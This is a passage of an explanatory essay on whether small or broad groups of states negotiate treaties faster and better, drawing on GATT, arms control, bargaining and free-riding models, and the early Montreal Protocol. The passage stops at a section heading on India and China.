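# Speed and inclusiveness in international AI negotiations: when a small, fast group does better than a broad, slow one

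## What speed and inclusiveness mean in treaty talks

A treaty is a written agreement between states that is binding under international law, and a state becomes bound only by consenting to it. Governments that want common rules for a trade, a weapon or a pollutant must therefore decide early whom to invite. They can bargain among the few states whose agreement seems necessary, usually between two and about thirty. Diplomats call these minilateral or small-group talks. Or they can open the talks to all or almost all states, as most United Nations conferences do. People usually expect a small group to finish sooner and a broad one to bind more states.

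The best-known contrast between a small, fast negotiation and a broad, slow one comes from trade. In 1947, 23 governments meeting in Geneva took six months to agree on 45,000 tariff reductions in the first round of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). In November 2001, the members of GATT's successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), opened the Doha round. Ten years later the organisation had grown to more than 150 members, and they still had no deal. The economists Moser and Rose compared the two rounds in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) and were pessimistic about any future global round. Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026) reports no real progress in any official WTO negotiation for at least two years.

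The comparison is imperfect, partly because the 1947 round dealt with tariffs alone, while later rounds took on services, agriculture and intellectual property. The six-month figure also depends on the starting date. *The GATT years*, the WTO's own history, says 15 countries began tariff talks in December 1945, 22 months before the signing on 30 October 1947. The same 23 governments were also part of a broader negotiation, with more than 50 countries, over a charter for an International Trade Organization that would cover employment, investment and commodity agreements as well as trade. Those talks were not especially slow. The final conference opened in Havana in November 1947 and agreed the charter the following March. The charter failed afterwards, when the United States government announced in 1950 that it would not ask Congress to ratify it.

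The broad talks of the 1940s produced a text but never a treaty in force. The stages an agreement goes through explain why these are different achievements.

### From mandate to entry into force

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which codifies the law on making treaties, is a convenient example. A General Assembly resolution of 5 December 1966 provided its mandate. Delegates negotiated for about fifteen weeks in Vienna, over two sessions in the spring of 1968 and the spring of 1969. They adopted the text on 22 May 1969 and opened it for signature the next day. It entered into force on 27 January 1980.

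The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that adoption fixes the form and content of a treaty's text but binds no state. Signing usually does not bind a state either, though one that signs subject to ratification must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, and the time between signing and ratifying lets its government win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that took no part in the talks can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force once its own conditions are met, commonly a fixed number of ratifications, and binds only the states that have consented.

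The Vienna Convention therefore took fifteen weeks, two and a half years or thirteen years, depending on what one counts. For comparing formats (the rules on who attends, who drafts, how the meeting decides and by when), the most useful interval runs from the start of negotiations to the adoption of a text, because the format governs that period most directly. Later steps depend heavily on national legislatures. Moser and Rose use a similar measure, from the announcement that talks will begin to the day the parties reach a deal, which often falls weeks or months before the signing ceremony.

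Measuring a treaty's speed also requires counting the time before and after formal negotiations. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing negotiating body in Geneva, began substantive talks on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests in January 1994, and the General Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, a little under three years later. But UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, from the UN's disarmament office, reports that the Conference had already created a body to address a test ban in 1982, and that disagreement over its mandate held up progress for years. It also reports that the treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states on an annexed list have ratified it. That had still not happened thirty years after adoption, though Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) counts every signatory as compliant.

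Governments sometimes shorten the wait by applying a treaty provisionally. The 23 governments did this in 1948, and their tariff cuts took effect within eight months of signing.

### Depth, breadth and what happens later

A quick agreement is worth little if it changes nothing. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives a widely used definition of a treaty's depth: how far it makes states change their behaviour, compared with how they would have acted if there had been no treaty. For example, the United States cut its tariffs by 35 percent in the first GATT round, and that figure is a measure of depth if we assume it would otherwise have left them unchanged. Such an assumption is the weak point of any measure of depth, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using either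 the situation at signing or the earlier trend as a stand-in, but they admit that both are crude.

Their paper warns against judging treaties by how well states comply. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras with reduced rehearsal budgets make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that those orchestras switched to easier pieces. States likewise tend to choose treaties they can keep.

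A simple model from Downs and colleagues shows why deep cooperation is hard to sustain. Two states would each charge a 100 percent tariff if they had no treaty. Either can gain in the short run by cheating on an agreed cut, and the only penalty is that the other suspends the treaty. A threat to suspend it for two periods is enough to protect a 5 percent cut. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the suspension has to last longer. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can protect a cut of only about 37 percent. These numbers depend on the payoffs the model assumes, but the pattern holds whenever temptation grows faster than benefit. A near-perfect compliance record may therefore be a sign that a treaty is undemanding.

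Breadth is how many states an agreement binds and what share of the regulated activity they account for. A few states can account for most of the activity, so the number of states alone can badly understate what a group can do. The 23 governments that agreed to cut tariffs in 1947 conducted about 80 percent of world trade, according to the Hinrich Foundation, a trade research body, though the WTO puts the trade affected by the cuts themselves at about a fifth of the world total.

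Durability is whether members stay in an agreement and keep to it. GATT lasted 47 years, though it was officially provisional throughout. But members can stay in an agreement without keeping to it. WTO historians concede that by the early 1980s, Western governments were making market-sharing deals and subsidising farm exports in ways that undermined GATT's credibility.

Widening means admitting more states to an agreement that a smaller group made first. In the 1970s a minority of GATT members, mainly industrialised ones, signed separate "codes" on matters such as customs valuation and technical standards. In the next round, negotiators amended several of these codes and turned them into commitments for all members. Such widening is common, and according to *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, many multilateral organisations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually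 hope to have.

Dilution is the loss of depth that occurs when negotiators weaken a treaty's obligations so that more states will join or stay. The Arms Trade Treaty regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Governments fail to agree on an Arms Trade Treaty* recounts that governments that wanted strict rules made several compromises during the talks because every participant had to find the text acceptable. In a broad negotiation, dilution tends to happen before the treaty is adopted. A small group can postpone it, but if the group later needs more members, it may face the same demands to weaken its text.

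### Who is in the room, and how the room decides

The Arms Trade Treaty also shows how much the outcome of talks can depend on the decision rule. On 28 March 2013, after two weeks of final talks in New York, the conference president asked whether he could adopt the text by consensus. Iran, North Korea and Syria objected, and Syria's delegate read out a UN legal adviser's opinion that consensus means adoption without formal objection. Mexico's delegate then proposed adopting the text anyway, arguing that the United Nations had no real definition of consensus, and several delegations backed him. Russia's delegate called this a manipulation of consensus. The objectors prevailed, according to the United Nations' *Efforts to Replace Piecemeal System of Global Arms Restraint with Binding Treaty* (2013). Under this rule, participants can let a text pass without approving of it, but any one of them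 can block it by formally objecting.

Five days later the treaty went to the General Assembly. The text and the objectors were the same, and the only change was a rule that let members vote. They approved it by 154 to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to MercoPress' *UN approves first-ever historic arms trade treaty with 23 abstentions* (2013).

The nuclear test ban treaty had stalled in a similar way. The Conference on Disarmament had 61 members in 1996 and worked by consensus, so India's opposition was enough to block the treaty there, as the Nuclear Weapon Archive describes. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, a much larger body, which approved it within weeks. The number of states and their decision rule are separate variables, so it makes sense to check for a veto before blaming a deadlock on the number of states.

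Group size and the decision rule interact. Suppose each state had an independent one percent chance of objecting to a given text. Twenty-three states would reach consensus about 79 percent of the time, and 153 states only about 21 percent of the time, while a two-thirds vote would almost never fail in either group. Real objections are not independent, and states often threaten them to extract concessions, so these figures don't predict how actual talks would go. But they suggest that adding states lowers the chance of agreement much more under consensus than under voting.

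Treaty negotiators do not have to decide by consensus. Article 9 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention lets an international conference adopt a treaty by two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Negotiators often prefer consensus because states that lose a vote can still refuse to join the treaty. China, Russia and India abstained on the Arms Trade Treaty, and China and Russia are among the world's largest arms exporters. States can also block a treaty after it has been adopted. The General Assembly outvoted India on the nuclear test ban, but any of the 44 states listed in that treaty, including India, can keep it from entering into force.

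The third common rule is opting in, where willing states make an agreement among themselves and the others stay out. In trade, this is called a plurilateral deal. Such deals can be large (one on investment facilitation has 128 participants), but Trade β Blog reports that they remain blocked from the WTO's structure. Opting in avoids the veto only while the willing states don't need the institution's approval. Members were still arguing over the place of these deals in October 2026, when WTO (2026) summaries of the reform talks listed proposals on the subject from China, India and the United Kingdom.

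Broad talks also include smaller ones. In those same reform discussions, members supported small-group consultations alongside the full meetings, provided that the groups stayed transparent and representative. These conditions matter because even a conference open to every state can leave most of them out of the drafting. In 2013, for example, India's delegate complained that the final arms trade text bore the "telltale marks" of carve-outs that a few countries had arranged behind the scenes.

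### Small, like-minded, or decisive

People who recommend "a smaller group" may mean any of three things. One is a group with few members. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* cites I2U2 as an example of speed. The leaders of this partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States held a summit within a year of its formation. That is quick, but four governments can hold a summit without any of them giving something up.

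Another is a group of like-minded states, which already want roughly the same rules. Such a group can be large. Kimball, in *Arms Trade Treaty Moves to UN Assembly*, counts more than 90 countries that joined in moving the blocked arms treaty to the General Assembly. Like-minded states agree easily because the agreement requires little that they would not do anyway. By the definition above, that makes it shallow for its members, unless it helps them do together what none would risk alone. Kharas, Snower and Strauss (2020), in *The Future of Multilateralism*, argue that rules among like-minded countries cannot replace global ones, because global problems need concerted action by the whole world. This objection is strongest when the states causing the problem are outside the group.

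The third is a group that contains the powers whose conduct decides the outcome, including rivals. The 23 countries of 1947 came close to this for trade. The G20, a forum of large economies with around 85 percent of world output, comes close for economic policy, though the World Economic Forum concedes that it sometimes struggles to reach consensus. Membership depends on the subject, because the states that matter for tariffs are not the same as those that matter for nuclear tests. Because such a group tends to include rivals, it can be slow even when it is small. Much of the enthusiasm for small groups assumes that they will agree as easily as like-minded states and also include the powers that decide the outcome, but it is not obvious how often a single group does both.

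### Five questions for each negotiation

Negotiations over ozone, landmines and computer chips differ in almost everything, but the same five questions apply to each.

1. Who was at the table, and under what rule? This includes who held the pen, and whether the states whose conduct mattered most were present.
2. How long did the text take? The clock runs from the start of negotiations to adoption, with the wait for entry into force counted separately.
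3. How deep was it, compared with what the members would probably have done anyway?
4. Who stayed? A state can leave formally, or remain a member and stop complying.
5. What did widening do to it? New members may bring exemptions and weaker obligations with them, or the agreement may grow stricter as it grows.

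## Why more parties slow a bargain, and how admitting states in stages can help

Governments usually object on purpose, because an objection can win them something, but the consensus arithmetic for 23 and 153 states treated objections as accidents. In 1956 the economist Thomas Schelling described how negotiators can make public statements that arouse opinion at home, so that voters leave them no room to concede. Turkey's president seemed to do something similar in 2022, when Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, a military alliance whose members must all approve any new member. He resisted in public, and expert observers read this as an attempt to extract concessions from the United States and other allies. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) uses both examples to motivate a model of how such posturing causes delay.

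### Holding out when everyone must agree

In the model, n players bargain in rounds over how to divide a benefit of fixed size. At the start of each round, every player announces the smallest share it will accept. Each announcement holds with probability ρ, independently of the others, and a player whose announcement holds cannot vote for anything less. Otherwise the announcement fails, perhaps because new information has given the government an excuse to retreat. Everyone sees which announcements held. One player, picked at random, then proposes a division, and the rest vote. If too few accept, the players make new announcements in the next round. Delay leaves the players worse off because they value a later benefit less.

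Suppose the rule is unanimity and every player makes the toughest demand that could ever succeed: the whole benefit, less the bare minimum that would keep the others from preferring to wait. No division satisfies two such demands at once. A round therefore succeeds only if no announcement holds or exactly one does, and the chance of that is

(1 − ρ)ⁿ + nρ(1 − ρ)ⁿ⁻¹.

If ρ = 0.5, each announcement is as likely to hold as to fail, and the chance falls quickly as players join. The last column below assumes one round a year and a benefit that loses 3 percent of its value for each year of delay.

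| Players | Chance that a round succeeds | Average number of rounds | Share of the benefit lost to delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 2 | 3% |
| 5 | 19% | 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 1% | 93 | 73% |

Nobody backs down because a player gains nothing by lowering its demand slightly. The lower demand is still incompatible with anyone else's. To make a deal possible alongside one other firm demand, the player would have to drop to the bare minimum, which is no more than it can expect from waiting. Miettinen and Vanberg prove that under unanimity this standoff is always an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

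The standoff is the worst case, and players can sometimes avoid it. If each asks for an equal share, they agree in the first round. This moderate equilibrium exists only when announcements are reliable enough. Specifically, ρ must be at least ((n − 1)/(2n − 1)) raised to the power 1/(n − 1), or about 0.63 for three players, 0.82 for five and 0.92 for ten. Below that level, a player gains by asking for more than an equal share in the hope that another player's commitment will fail. This gamble is more tempting in larger groups because it is more likely that at least one player will give way. With ρ = 0.5, any group of three or more that needs unanimity will face some delay, though not necessarily as much as in the table.

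The delay disappears if the rule requires all players but one to agree. A proposer can then leave out whichever player demands the most, so each player lowers its demands to avoid being left out. This continues until no player demands more than it could expect to gain by waiting, and they agree in the first round. The same holds for any rule short of unanimity. Miettinen and Vanberg suggest that an all-but-one rule might suit the European Union, where a 2020 survey of diplomats found only six governments in favour of extending the existing majority rule to more subjects. Removing a single state's power to block decisions is a smaller change than letting 55 percent of the members outvote the rest.

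The model leaves out the harm a decision does to players who lose the vote. With three players and majority rule, for example, the proposer takes more than two thirds of the benefit and one of the others gets nothing. In treaty talks, a state in that position can stay out. The model also assumes that players know each other's preferences and that commitments expire after each round, but a promise to voters can bind a government for years. Miettinen and Vanberg point out that the Doha round stalled after the WTO had enlarged, as their theory would predict. This is weak evidence, because the number of subjects under negotiation had also grown.

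Meeting more often might help. When little time passes between an announcement and the vote, commitments rarely fail in that time, so players no longer gain by betting that someone else's commitment will fail, and the moderate equilibrium always exists. But the standoff also remains possible. The finding also depends on players being able to renew their commitments as often as they meet.

### Why large coalitions lose members

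Even if no state holds out for better terms, some may prefer to stay outside the treaty because they can benefit from it without taking on its obligations. Models going back to *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) use this free-riding to explain why so few countries join demanding agreements.

Suppose N identical countries can each cut pollution by some amount q. Every country gains b from each unit that anyone cuts, and pays (c/2)q² for its own cuts, so each further unit costs more than the last. Its payoff is

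b × total abatement − (c/2)q².

A country on its own cuts until the cost of one more unit, cq, equals its own gain, b. It therefore cuts b/c. The k members of an agreement choose whatever is best for them as a group. Since each unit now benefits k countries, they continue until cq equals kb, and each member cuts kb/c. Summing everyone's cuts gives each member a payoff of

(b²/c) × (N − k + k²/2).

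If one member leaves, it falls back to cutting b/c. The other k − 1 members also cut a little less, because each unit now benefits one member fewer. The leaver's payoff is

(b²/c) × (N − k + (k − 1)² + ½).

A member stays only if the first amount is at least as large as the second. This simplifies to k² − 4k + 3 ≤ 0, or (k − 1)(k − 3) ≤ 0, which holds only when k lies between one and three. At most three countries stay in, whatever the values of b, c and N. For ten countries, with b and c both set to 1, the numbers are:

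| Members | Total abatement | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Each of the ten countries gets 9.5 without an agreement and 50 if all of them join, but any one country could then raise its payoff to 81.5 by leaving. The stable group of three raises total abatement from 10 to 16, far below the 100 that would be best for all ten together. With a hundred countries, a group of three would raise it from 100 to 106, while the best total would be 10,000. Barrett likewise concluded that self-enforcing agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource.

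The exact number of members depends on the model. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* and report that models of this kind typically produce coalitions of two or three, and never more than four if benefits and costs are both quadratic. Making countries unequal doesn't necessarily produce larger coalitions. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) proves that coalitions of unequal countries have at most two members in its model. Other models with unequal countries do produce larger coalitions, but only by including states that suffer little from pollution and contribute little to reducing it, which adds breadth without much depth.

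The result of three should not be read as a general limit on the size of treaties. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, studied a game with many players, each tempted to cheat, and found that the number able to sustain full cooperation depends on the problem. For some problems even three countries cannot sustain it, while for others as many as 200 can.

Whether a government stays also depends on what it expects the others to do if it leaves. The derivation assumes that they would carry on, only a little less ambitiously. If one departure ended the whole agreement, a government that left the group of ten would see its payoff fall from 50 to 9.5, so everyone would stay. Grabisch and colleagues describe an assumption between these extremes, in which governments consider whether others would follow them out. In the ten-country example, a group of five would then stay together.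 A government that left the five would expect one more to leave, which would reduce the group to the stable three, and would end up with 15.5 instead of 17.5.

Penalties for leaving also change the result, but they must grow with the group. In the ten-country example, a member gains 1.5 by leaving a group of four and 31.5 by leaving the full group. Penalties also don't give outsiders a reason to join, as Grabisch and colleagues show using four countries, only three of which suffer from pollution. Without an exit penalty, their process of joining and leaving always ends with two members. With a penalty of at least 1.424 units, no country wants to leave the full group. For comparison, the country that pollution doesn't harm has a payoff of 4.5 on its own and, before any compensation, about 3.1 in the full group. But the full group forms only if this country happens to sign up first, which has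 a probability of about 19 percent in their set-up. Otherwise, two of the vulnerable countries sign and the process stops.

A club good, a benefit that members can withhold from outsiders, does give countries a reason to stay. If members of the group of ten could withhold all the benefits of their cuts, a country that left would benefit only from its own small effort, and its payoff would be 0.5 instead of 81.5. How much members can withhold depends on the subject. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) treats exclusion as possible but with some difficulty. Exclusion is fairly easy in trade, where a government can charge different tariffs to different countries. It is impractical for the direct benefits of lower carbon emissions, so Nordhaus's proposed climate club relies on tariffs against outsiders instead.

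Negotiators can also set a high ratification threshold. If the treaty bound nobody until all ten countries had ratified, a country that refused would get 9.5, the payoff without any agreement, so it could not free-ride. But each of the ten could then block the treaty, which rewards holding out. The nuclear test ban treaty, which requires ratification by 44 listed states, opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force.

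### Admitting states in stages

If a large group bargains slowly and a demanding treaty attracts few members, one response is to begin with those few and admit the rest later, an approach called sequential construction. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made the best-known case for it in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They focus on the order in which an organisation admits states and how quickly it does so, a choice that other theorists had neglected.

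Suppose 31 states are numbered by how much cooperation they want, from state 1, which wants the most, to state 31, which wants the least. All of them must follow a single policy, and changing it takes two thirds of the votes, or 21 out of 31. If the policy matches what state 21 wants, states 1 to 20 would prefer a stricter one, but they are one vote short. If it matches what state 11 wants, states 12 to 31 would prefer a looser one, but they are also one vote short. Neither side has enough votes to change any policy between those two points.

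A group that includes everyone from the start usually begins with little cooperation. If it tightens its policy in small steps, it stops at the level state 21 prefers, even though 20 members want to go further.

Now suppose the five keenest states begin on their own, with a policy at the preference of state 3, the middle one, and then admit states 6, 7 and 8 one at a time. Each newcomer wants a looser policy, but the number of votes needed to loosen it also rises. With six members, it takes four votes, and only states 4, 5 and 6 want the change. With seven members, it takes five votes and four states want the change, and with eight, it takes six and five want it. The policy doesn't change until state 9 joins. Six of the nine members then want it looser, which is two thirds, so it shifts to state 4's preference. It stays there because only five of the nine want it any looser.

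By the same arithmetic, the policy moves one place for every three further members. When all 31 have joined, it matches state 11's preference, the strictest point in the range where an inclusive group could have become stuck. Both groups end with the same members and voting rule, so only the order of admission changed the result.

The result depends largely on the voting rule. Under a simple majority, the policy would follow the middle member's preference and end at state 16's, while under consensus it would stay at state 3's because any founder could veto a looser policy. So although the veto makes an agreement slower to write, it can also keep the agreement from being weakened as members join. But a newcomer could also veto any attempt to make it stricter.

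All this assumes that the later states want to join. State 20 has no vote while it is outside, but it can stay out if it would rather have no treaty than one set at state 7's preference. The case for sequential construction assumes that outsiders become more willing over time, so that the group can admit each state once it is ready for something close to the existing policy. There are plausible reasons why they might. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* lists the spread of liberal trade theory and better information about environmental damage among the causes of governments' rising demand for cooperation. States may also watch the founders and find the policy less burdensome than they had feared.

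But outsiders may not become more willing to join. A government may become attached to the advantages of staying out, and in the free-riding model the reward for staying out grows as the group expands. If outsiders remain unwilling, the founders must either stay a small group or weaken the terms after all. While the founders wait, the states that want the least cooperation have no obligations, and those states may be causing most of the problem. The staged approach is therefore safest when outsiders are likely to change their minds soon or can do little harm in the meantime. Negotiators have to judge this separately for each subject.

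### When members may take on different obligations

The sequential model also assumes that every member adopts the same policy. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that this assumption alone creates the conflict between breadth and depth. In his example, three states surround a polluted body of water. Two of them care a great deal about cleaning it up and the third does not. Letting the two pollute more would not win over the third, which wants a lenient limit for itself but would rather the others polluted less. All three gain if the treaty sets strict limits for the two and a looser limit for the third that is still below its present pollution.

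Gilligan's formal model generalises the example. Each state has a preferred level of pollution for itself and wants every other state's pollution to be zero. One state proposes a treaty that names the members and sets a separate pollution limit for each. The proposer wants the best terms it can get, but every invited state must prefer the treaty to further bargaining and must have a reason to comply afterwards. In equilibrium, the proposer invites every state. Gilligan proves that adding a member never raises the limit of any other member except the proposer, whose limit the result does not cover.

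The proof is by contradiction. Suppose adding a state did loosen another member's limit. Gilligan shows that all the other members' limits would then have to loosen too, and that the proposer would have to accept a stricter limit for itself. But the proposer could do better by keeping the new limits for itself and the newcomer and restoring the old, stricter limits for the other members. Those members were already willing to accept the old limits and would now get more in return, so they would still sign and comply, and the proposer would face less pollution. The treaty with looser limits therefore couldn't have been the proposer's best offer.

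He illustrates the result with five states. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. If the four make a treaty without the fifth, they cut their combined emissions to about 1.5, the fifth still emits 2, and the total is about 3.5. If all five take part, the fifth cuts its emissions only to 1.34, but in exchange the other four cut their combined emissions to about 0.84, and the total falls to about 2.2. The broader treaty requires deeper cuts from the group as a whole and from three of the original four members. The fourth, the proposer, uses some of the gain to relax its own limit from 0.47 to 0.51.

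This weakens the case for keeping reluctant states out, but Gilligan's model also rules out free-riding by assumption. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty that round and bargaining continues, so a state can't refuse and still benefit from a treaty among the others. In the example, the fifth state would be better off outside a four-state treaty than inside the five-state one, and it joins only because its refusal would stop the others from going ahead. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation and notes that actual treaties rarely need every relevant state to ratify before they take effect.

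His theorem is also about the depth of an agreement and has little bearing on how quickly states reach one. Bargaining in the model always ends in the first round, because every state knows what the others will accept and none can commit itself to a tougher position. In real talks, giving each state its own obligation may add to the delay, because each can hold out for a better number and there are more terms to dispute than under a uniform rule.

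Some agreements must give all members the same obligations. States that share a currency have one money supply, and those in a customs union charge one tariff to the outside world. When the European Community introduced its common tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War. Technical standards also belong in this group when they are useful only if everyone uses the same one. In these cases the common policy is a compromise among all the members' preferences, so admitting a reluctant state moves the policy towards what that state wants. Gilligan accepts that excluding some states may then be the only way to reach agreement, and he interprets the early debates about a "multi-speed" monetary union this way.

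In other cases, a uniform obligation is a political choice. Stone and colleagues model a leading state that demands the same effort from everyone in its coalition, and they find that this creates a trade-off between breadth and depth. A very powerful leader settles for a narrow group that contributes a lot, while a weaker one gathers a broader group that contributes less. The leader could avoid part of the trade-off by asking less of some members, though other governments might consider that unfair. The European Union has sometimes replaced identical rules with mutual recognition, under which members accept each other's different rules. Gilligan suggests that this may have been a way to cope with a larger and more varied membership.

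Negotiators therefore first need to establish whether the agreement requires one common rule. If it does, starting with willing states can preserve a strict policy that a larger group would never have adopted. If it doesn't, giving reluctant states tailored obligations may achieve more than leaving them out, as long as something besides goodwill discourages free-riding.

### Terms that last are worth fighting over

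Starting with a small group doesn't guarantee a quick agreement, because even two states can spend years deciding which of several good deals to accept. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, connects this delay to how long the states expect the agreement to matter. Earlier theorists mostly thought a long future helped cooperation, because states that care about later years have more to lose from retaliation and so more reason to keep their promises. Fearon agrees, but adds that these states also have more to gain from holding out for better terms at the start.

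His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both are worse off without an agreement while they wait. The value of winning is the yearly difference between the two deals, added up over the life of the agreement. A state that cares more about the future values that total more and minds a year's delay less, and for both reasons it will hold out longer.

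Let x and y be the yearly value to one state of its preferred deal and of the other deal, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let c₁ and c₂ be the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r the rate at which they discount the future. If they don't settle at once, the expected wait is

(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, winning is worth 20 percent more than giving in (x = 1, y = 0, and both costs are 5). If governments discount the future by 10 percent a year, the average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is about 63 percent. If they discount it by only 2 percent, the same formula gives an average wait of five years, and the chance of agreement within a year falls to about 18 percent. These figures are for the slowest equilibrium in the model, and others are quicker.

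Fearon acknowledges that allowing only two deals makes a standoff more likely than it would be if the states could compromise. In standard models where states can offer any compromise and know each other's preferences, they typically agree at once. When they are unsure how badly the other side needs a deal, predictions vary, but long delays remain possible because a state can hold out to show that it can tolerate delay. He also notes that governments seldom bargain seriously over agreements they don't expect to be able to enforce. Studies of actual negotiations may therefore overstate how much haggling over terms hinders agreement compared with cheating, because the cases in which cheating was the main problem never reached negotiation.

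Fearon's argument is especially relevant to sequential construction. In the example with 31 states, the founders' policy moves only eight places while membership grows from five to 31. Founders who foresee this have more reason to hold out over the details, because they are setting terms for many others and for a long time. A shorter-lasting agreement would lower the stakes. He finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will be short-lived, as when central banks act together to steady a currency. But a short term also weakens the threat of future retaliation that keeps members to their promises, so it suits modest commitments better than deep ones.

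## The ozone treaty: a small start that widened and grew stricter

The ozone treaty grew stricter as it gained members, unlike the founding group in the 31-state example, which gradually loosens its policy as it admits the other states one at a time. In September 1987, 24 states and the European Economic Community signed the treaty, promising to halve their use of a few chemicals. It now has 198 parties, and they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, as the head of the treaty's Ozone Secretariat told delegates in November 2026.

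The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did the most damage to it. Manufacturers used them as refrigerants, to make insulating foam and to clean computer chips. Halons, a related group used in fire extinguishers, were also very destructive. CFCs are stable and safe to handle, and scientists took decades to realise that they were harmful in the upper atmosphere.

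### Nine months of talks

The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, brought together 28 countries and was adopted on 22 March 1985, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. It covered research, monitoring and cooperation but set no limits, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* says this disappointed many people. However, the delegates also asked the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) to reopen talks on a binding agreement, with 1987 as the target. Two months later, scientists reported in *Nature* that a hole had opened in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so diplomats already had a mandate and a deadline when the subject became urgent.

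Formal talks started in December 1986 and produced the Montreal Protocol nine months later, according to the National Security Archive (2024), which publishes US government documents. Countries agreed on the text thirty months after the 1985 mandate.

Dozens of countries attended the final conference, but most of the bargaining was between the United States and the EEC. Robert Reinstein negotiated the article on controls for the United States. In an oral history from ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, he said that developing countries were "basically absent", although the Americans had urged them, especially South Korea, to come. This is slightly overstated, since Mexico and Panama were among the signatories. Industrialised countries accounted for about 90 percent of consumption and almost all production, so the states that mattered most in 1987 took part. The group was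 small because other countries stayed away, so none could later complain of having been excluded.

The talks were difficult even though there were few participants. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40 percent of their output, so under such a limit they could have kept supplying their own market and left foreign customers to bear the shortage. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission agreed that the only solution was to limit both. Their instructions prevented either of them from proposing this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it, then called her idea interesting and promised to take it home. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) resisted the compromise until the final session in Montreal.

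The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the original terms. Each party had to hold its CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. From 1992, halon consumption could not exceed its 1986 level. The last CFC cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the parties, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it, so a large enough minority could keep it in place.

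Negotiators had already weakened the text in places. EEC members could meet their consumption limits jointly, and producers could exceed their limits by 10 to 15 percent, partly to supply developing countries. A state with factories under construction could add their output to its 1986 baseline, which suited the Soviet Union's five-year plan.

The protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and they represented two thirds of 1986 consumption. This was a critical mass clause, which delays an agreement until its members cover a stated share of the activity. It assured the first governments to ratify that they would not have to cut alone. Unlike the nuclear test ban, which lists 44 states that must ratify, the clause required no particular country to ratify, so only countries that together held more than a third of consumption could have blocked the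 protocol. The protocol took effect on time. By the end of 1988, 29 countries and the EEC had joined, representing 83 percent of consumption, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director of the United Nations Environment Programme* (1989).

### A ban on trade with outsiders

A country that stayed out of the protocol would still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, so the founders restricted trade with non-parties to give them a reason to join. Within a year of the protocol taking effect, each party had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, a party could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption, so those exports counted against its own allowance. The parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties, and to study whether they could restrict goods made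 with the chemicals but not containing them, mainly electronics.

The ban was meant to show countries such as South Korea that they would gain nothing commercially by staying out of the treaty. Reinstein gave the example of a Korean refrigerator. The substitutes for CFCs were then more expensive and slightly less efficient, so a manufacturer that kept using CFCs could have undercut its American competitors. South Korea missed the Montreal conference but sent delegates to the next major negotiation, in London in 1990.

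The ban did little harm to the countries that wrote it, because they made nearly all of the world's CFCs and had few imports to lose. Their main worry was that it might conflict with GATT rules, which forbid discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail. They therefore let a non-party keep trading if it could show that it was applying equivalent controls. Reinstein told ADST that this applied only to Colombia, that everybody joined in the end, and that "we never had to impose restrictions."

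He helped write the clause, so he is a good source on its purpose, but he can only infer why other governments joined. The threat was serious, though, because with 83 percent of consumption inside the agreement, an exporter that stayed out stood to lose most of its potential customers, and an importer most of its suppliers. It was weaker against countries with a large home market and their own chemical industry, such as India and China, the two most important outsiders.

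### Winning over India and China

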